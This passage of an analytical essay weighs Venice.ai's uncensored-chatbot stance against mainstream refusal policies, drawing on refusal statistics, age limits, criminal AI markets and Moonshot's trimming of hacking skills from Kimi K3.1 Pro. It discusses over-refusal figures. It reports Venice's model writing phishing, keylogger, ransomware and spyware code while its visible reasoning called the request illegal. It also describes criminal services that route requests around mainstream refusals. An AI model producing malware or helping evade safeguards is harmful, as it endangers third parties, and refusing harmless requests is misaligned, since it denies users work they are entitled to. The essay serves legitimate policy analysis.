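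The notice leaves out who wrote the questions, how many there were, what counted as a refusal and which version of Claude was tested. All three percentages would fit a test of 45 questions, with 1, 32 and 29 refusals, although a larger test could produce them too. If there were only 45, a second refusal would have doubled Venice's rate, and the true rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be as high as 12 per cent. Even so, a test that small would be enough to show that Venice's model, which was retrained to refuse less, refuses less often than Claude.

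The choice of questions matters much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 per cent of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism in permissive places, so a test on which Claude refuses 71 per cent must consist largely of questions that somebody expected it to refuse. GPT-4o-mini's results also varied greatly depending on who set the test. It refused almost two-thirds of Venice's questions. On FAR.AI's harmful persuasion requests, it was one of only two models, out of the twelve in the original test, that complied even more readily than Gemini 3 Pro.

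Even a well-described test would not show good judgement if it reported only an overall refusal rate. Suppose a test has 50 harmless questions and 50 requests for help with fraud or violence. A model with perfect judgement refuses only the harmful requests, so its refusal rate is 50 per cent. A model that helps with every harmful request and refuses two harmless questions has a refusal rate of 2 per cent. On Venice's measure the second model is far better, though it was wrong 52 times and the first was never wrong. A useful test would report separately how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones, but people would still argue about which requests are harmful.

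Voorhees might reply that the second group should be empty because creating content harms no one. On that view, every refusal is a mistake and a single number is enough. But reading the number this way assumes his view, so the number can't be evidence for it. Customers who don't share his view can learn from the 2.2 per cent figure only that the model will probably do what they ask.

The comparison is also old. By August 2026, Venice was itself offering Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A rate measured on an unnamed Claude model from 2025 or earlier is weak evidence about either. Venice could rerun the test on the models it now sells and publish the questions.

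## The case for limits, and what happens without them

Many of the rules that the large AI companies publish protect people outside the conversation, which conflicts with Voorhees's premise that talk with a machine has no victim. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates terrorism, self-harm or intimate images made without consent. Under a late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the company's services "must never be used to exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18". OpenAI also forbids exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content and encouraging them to diet unhealthily. In November 2026 it released a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

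Of these rules, only the one on self-harm is clearly paternalistic when the user is an adult. In a similar case in *On Liberty*, Mill would let a passer-by pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Where the danger was uncertain, he thought a warning was enough, unless the person was a child, delirious or too agitated to think. A chatbot always has time to give a warning, which supports Voorhees's argument. But it often can't tell whether the user is a child or in a crisis, and Mill thought a warning might not be enough for such people.

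People outside the conversation can also get hurt. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed criminal uses of AI in 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. They describe apps that turn an ordinary social media photo into a fake nude, sometimes for free, so a blackmailer no longer needs a real compromising picture. They also warn that the number of AI-made child abuse images makes it harder for police to find real children who need rescuing, which means the fakes can harm children who don't appear in them.

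Users may need protection from encouragement as well as from information. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter said encouragement worried him most. Some models that people have altered to stop them refusing respond to a plan to build a bomb with enthusiasm, and Hunter imagined the effect on somebody with no other social contact. Someone reading a library book on explosives gets no such encouragement. However, refusals don't reliably prevent this sort of harm. According to the same story, people have used the popular chatbots to plan mass violence, and some parents accuse those chatbots of encouraging their children to hurt themselves.

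### Refusing less, except to teenagers

The companies consider needless refusals a drawback, and Sam Altman has complained about them in terms close to Voorhees's. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had none. He promised to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

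OpenAI had already changed how its models decline requests. GPT-5 came with "safe completions", which *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 has arrived* contrasts with the company's former refusal-based system. The model is meant to give as much of an answer as it safely can, so that a worrying word in a question no longer triggers a refusal. This is an obvious improvement for the person cleaning a bathroom, but it could also make limits harder to see unless the answer includes a note of what was left out.

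Anthropic sets different limits for different models. In Claude Fable 5, questions about biology and chemistry trigger a fallback instead of the normal handling. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company dropped the fallback for Claude Opus 5 because it considers that model less dangerous in those subjects. If Anthropic simply disapproved of people learning biology, it would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

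OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise on erotica. It delayed the planned "adult mode" twice before shelving it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. In September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted erotica and the feature had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Voorhees's charge of paternalism is accurate here in the strict sense, since worry about emotional attachment is a reason to protect the same adults who asked for the feature.

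OpenAI has moved faster on separating users by age. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August 2026 the company began giving a stricter version of ChatGPT to every under-18 it could detect. That version avoids romantic language, doesn't imply that it has feelings, and has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. If a company can identify teenagers, it has less reason to apply the same limits to adults. But Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the non-profit Common Sense Media found that October that the protections weren't working as described.

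Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, attacks the same policy from the opposite side to Voorhees. He argues that OpenAI has admitted it can make its chatbot less harmful, and that it leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable. Letting adults switch on the teenagers' limits would answer much of this complaint without imposing those limits on anyone else.

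### What a model adds that a pencil doesn't

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals from open-weight models, compared AI to a search engine when he spoke to NPR. His comparison is better than Voorhees's comparison to a pencil, which adds neither knowledge nor labour to what its owner writes. A search engine does provide knowledge, though it leaves most of the work to the person searching. Refusing to answer a question protects nobody if the answer would add nothing to what a search already turns up.

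In 2025 Certo, a company that sells phone-security software, tested whether Venice would help with cybercrime. Taylor describes four requests in *Unleashed AI*, and Venice met them all. It wrote a phishing email that looked like a genuine bank alert, meant to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link. It supplied code for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. It wrote ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and added a warning about using the code ethically. It also produced most of an Android spyware app for listening through a phone's microphone.

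Certo gains from alarming its readers, and an advertisement in the middle of the article reads "Certo makes it easy to detect" malicious apps. The tests also covered only four requests. Taylor calls the code functional but doesn't describe running it, and she writes that ChatGPT would refuse the spyware request but doesn't report trying it. She also quotes hacking forum posts recommending Venice, which show that some criminals were interested. Neither the posts nor the tests measure how many crimes people committed with it.

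CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai* gave a calmer assessment of the results. It described Venice's help as basic, far short of automating a whole attack or inventing new kinds of malware. The article considered the main danger to be that many more attackers would have tools that more or less work.

That seems right, so Venice mostly saved labour. A fluent writer could have composed the email alone, and Taylor herself notes that someone could find a ready-made keylogger online. But Venice would draft the program for a person who can't code, which a pencil can't do. It saves less work for a skilled criminal, who could already write the program or pay someone else to.

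In the spyware test, the model displayed its reasoning before its answer. According to Taylor, the reasoning described the request as illegal and unethical, then cited the model's instructions as the reason it had to comply. The instructions were apparently to answer any query "even if it's offensive or harmful". In 2025, Venice's chief technology officer, Jesse Proudman, had described a milder system prompt to the Seattle technology site GeekWire, which directed models to "speak freely and reduce concerns about offending people". On either account, Venice had written an instruction to push the model towards answering, which is as much a company's choice about content as an instruction to refuse.

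### Where criminals get their help

Ciancaglini and Sancho found that, at the end of 2025, the criminal market still depended on mainstream commercial models and had not moved to uncensored ones in large numbers. Sellers offer access to mainstream models with tricks that get around the refusals, and often pretend to have built their own. One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model on its own machines, but the evidence strongly suggested that it was passing requests to one or more mainstream models, including Google's. Anyone could download uncensored models, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judged none of them as powerful as the altered version of Gemini behind Xanthorox.

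This finding helps Voorhees in one respect. Closing Venice would have left most of this market as it was, and the refusals he objects to hadn't kept criminals away from the companies that use them. Anthropic disclosed that a group with suspected links to China had used Claude for espionage against governments. But a defender of refusals can argue that nobody would pay $300 a month to get around them unless they were an obstacle, and Venice charged $18.

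The reason to prefer a mainstream model was that it was more capable, but that advantage is shrinking. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WYSU. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed more than 6,000 models that users had altered in one popular way to stop them refusing requests, compared with about 600 in 2024. Voorhees says Venice is now almost as capable as ChatGPT. If he is right, a criminal who chooses Venice gives up less capability than in 2025.

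The commercial companies can also block users. Some experimental malware requests new code from a chatbot while it runs. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that this will become common, because the AI company can revoke the malware's access as soon as it discovers the attack. Nobody can revoke access to a model on a criminal's own computer. Venice runs a service and could close an account, but it keeps no transcripts, so it would have to catch the abuse as it happened or hear about it from somebody else.

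Nobody can say how much crime uncensored models cause, because a model on a private computer leaves no records with its developer and Venice chooses not to keep any. The evidence in the NPR story is anecdotal, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The claim may be false, since people boast in chat rooms. But when so little is recorded, the lack of better evidence is only slightly reassuring.

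### Voorhees's reply, and what it leaves unanswered

Voorhees told Chris that the risk of later misuse was "not a sufficient argument to limit speech with a machine". There is a good case for this position, since the law already punishes fraud and hacking, and a limit meant for criminals also affects everyone else. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that models without refusals are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Hunter said that police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack.

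Weidmann also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, the existing power structures will be locked in forever. This is a serious worry, and it doesn't depend on the claim that conversations have no victims. But it supports wide access to capable models more than it supports access to every possible answer, because a small business gains little bargaining power against Google from a model that writes ransomware on request.

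Voorhees does not say what argument would be sufficient. A pencil gives every fraudster the same negligible help, but a model's help grows with each generation, and a rule that ignores the amount of help will stay the same however much that help grows. He also discusses the freedom of the person typing but not the person who later loses their files. Punishing the deed instead of the words is attractive but requires the police to find the culprit, and a service that keeps no transcripts gives them little evidence. Voorhees could fairly reply that pencils keep no transcripts either and that most people would hate one that did.

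Voorhees's dismissal of critics who put safety before free speech covers both people who want to block rude jokes and people who want to block help with nerve gas.

Some people who work on catastrophic risks from AI would partly blame the companies for such dismissals. They argue that when a company blocks a swear word and calls it safety, the public comes to see safety as prudishness or politics and stops listening to warnings about graver dangers. They want separate names for the different kinds of work, and they want companies to admit when a filter exists to avoid lawsuits, since users resent that less than being told what is good for them. Others in the field think filters have only a small effect on its reputation. But the complaint fits Voorhees's answer well, and anyone who wants him to take the danger of bombs seriously would do better not to defend the refusal of a limerick at the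 same time.

### The limits Venice keeps

Venice also has limits, and some of them depend on payment. CPO Magazine reported that the free version kept some restrictions that an $18 subscription removed. In December 2025 the company hid the "mature filter" setting from non-subscribers, according to *Venice.ai Change Log November 25th* (2025). Having to pay may keep some children out, but it also prevents adults on the free version from setting that boundary for themselves, which is odd for a company that objects to others setting it.

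Venice also moderates its social feed, where users share what they have made. In February 2026 it improved the filtering of adult videos there. Moderating the feed fits Voorhees's view better, because he separates creating content from using it, and posting publicly is a use.

The safeguards against illegal activity are harder to assess. GeekWire reported in 2025 that the app had some, and in 2026 that Proudman said the same, but neither statement specifies what they block. Certo's results suggest that in 2025 they didn't stop requests for malware. Voorhees criticises the big platforms for opaque content policies, and he could set an example by publishing the details of these safeguards.

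According to AirDroid, Venice's terms set a minimum age of 13, and the company does nothing to verify users' ages. AirDroid sells parental-control software, so it has a commercial reason to worry parents. Voorhees's argument about respecting adults doesn't justify allowing 13-year-olds to use the service. OpenAI's version for teenagers has faults, but its design accounts for the fact that some users are children.

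In 2026 Venice was calling itself an "AI safety company", by which it means safety from surveillance.

In 2024 Voorhees vowed that Venice would never offer models from OpenAI or Anthropic. By 23 December 2025 Venice had dropped this limit, adding GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and announcing that it hosted "all leading frontier models". It added two more Claude models in February 2026, when the *Venice.ai Change Log* listed them beside a Chinese model labelled "Uncensored, unfiltered".

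Breaking the vow gave customers more choice, which Voorhees values, and he needn't be embarrassed that a better product changed his mind. But the decision doesn't fit well with his claim that Venice tests models for censorship and leaves some out. In July 2025 Venice was advertising how much more often Claude refused than its own model did. Five months later Venice was selling a Claude model, so a high refusal rate evidently doesn't disqualify a model that customers want. They seem to accept the refusals to get better answers.

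### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can limit what open-weight models are able to do too, even when the models refuse nothing. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from later training exercises, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

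Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar model trained without them solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, so a model slightly better at hacking was available to download.

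Moonshot had a reason to act before it published the weights. A company can watch for misuse of its own service and tighten the filters later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro to refuse less would not restore the material that was cut, so the gaps would remain even if a service like Venice offered the retrained model as uncensored. Teaching the model that material would take more work than changing a system prompt.

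No single request triggers this limit, so a user may never notice it. By Voorhees's standard, that makes it an invisible bar on the cage, except that Moonshot announced the cuts and published their effect. The cuts may also hurt lawful users. Moonshot says open-weight models can help organisations find flaws in old, neglected software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding them for defenders.

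About a week before the release, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot didn't cite the proposal as its reason. If the final rules cover published weights, a government will help decide what knowledge an open-weight model may contain, and Voorhees's phrase "the separation of mind and state" would fit that dispute better than it fits a refusal by ChatGPT.
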